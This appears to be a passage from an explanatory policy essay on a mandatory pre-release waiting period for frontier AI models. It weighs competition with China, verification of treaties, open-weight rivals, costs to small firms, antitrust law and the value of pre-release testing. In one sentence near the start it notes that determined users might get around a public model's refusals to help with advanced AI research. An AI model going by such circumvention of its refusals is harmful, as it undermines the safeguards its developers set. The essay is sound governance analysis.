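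Public release also helps rivals, who can use the model for their own research or train their models on its answers. The AI Futures Project considers this perhaps the biggest drawback of releasing models sooner. Patel suggests that the public version could refuse to help with advanced AI research, but determined users might get around the refusals.

### Rivals that the rule does not bind

A US law would not bind a company in China. If a 60-day wait delays American companies by about four months, a Chinese rival that starts six months behind (an invented figure) would end up only two months behind. Amodei opposes a full pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He would keep US controls on chip exports, which could slow Chinese companies and make a short wait less risky.

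Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the US lead over China. He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research and try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing.

Each country would need to know that the other was keeping to such a deal. David (in Somerville) (2026) writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools for this aren't ready. A treaty today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. IFP recommends using the existing US–China talks to prepare better methods.

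A waiting period also achieves less if a foreign company publishes an open-weight model that matches an American model still in its waiting period, because people can download the foreign one instead. The American company might use that model for its own research while it waits, unless the law covers models from other developers. A wait is therefore most useful for models that are clearly more capable than any available to download.

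### The cost to smaller companies and the public

Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller AI companies were unhappy that the White House kept its framework private. They can't prepare for a test without knowing its terms, which their larger rivals discussed at the White House. Publishing the rules would remove that advantage. The minimum capability level that annawang proposes would exempt companies whose models are far from the frontier.

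Even a public rule would probably cost a small company more relative to its income, because a large one can spread the cost of auditors and legal advice over more sales. If this drove some companies out, the race might slow down. In Gan's main version of the model, two racing companies have a 53% chance of causing a catastrophe, compared with 81% for four. But fewer companies would then control powerful AI, which is a danger in itself.

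Waiting also postpones the benefits of AI. Someone with a serious illness may not live to receive a treatment that arrives four months late. A wait that applies only to internal research postpones fewer of these benefits, because the public can use the current model in the meantime, but it would still delay later models.

Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how dangerous AI is. In Gan's model, if racing companies have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe, one more month of delay removes 33 times as much danger as needed to justify it. At 25%, it removes about seven times as much as needed. At 5%, the delay is barely worthwhile, and it stops being worthwhile if people discount the future at 4% a year instead of Gan's 3%. These calculations count only the companies' own stakes and leave out the patients who lose by waiting and the other people a catastrophe would harm.

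### Antitrust law

If competitors agree to develop their products more slowly, a court may treat the agreement as an illegal restriction on competition. A law firm that Gan cites says the Accord's regular meetings could raise this concern. US Justice Department guidance allows a more flexible test, the rule of reason, for qualifying joint research and standard-setting. Under this test, a court weighs an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition.

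Gan argues that antitrust law should treat safety and pacing standards differently from agreements on prices or output, but doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless. Companies that meet to discuss a waiting period could also discuss what to charge. A waiting period set by Congress would avoid much of this problem, because the companies would not need to make a deal with one another.

### A wait without useful testing

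A company could let 60 days pass and learn almost nothing about its model. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found a similar weakness in a proposal for mandatory testing by CAISI, the US government's AI evaluation centre. CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The rule's effectiveness would therefore depend on CAISI's ability to keep up with new models.

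One solution is to end the wait only when the developer has shown the model is safe enough. This gives the developer a reason to test well, but someone has to decide what counts as enough evidence. Lifland expects disputes over these decisions because the science of risk assessment is still immature. A fixed number of days is easier to enforce because an auditor needs only the date the developer registered the model.

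A fixed wait can at least give evaluators enough time. Sixty days is about twice as long as the 20 business days the EU's code of practice gives as an example, while Anthropic's 14 days include only 10 business days. To use the time well, a law could require the company to give evaluators full access from the first day and to publish what they tested. The company would then have little to gain from obstructing them, because it could not use the model any sooner.
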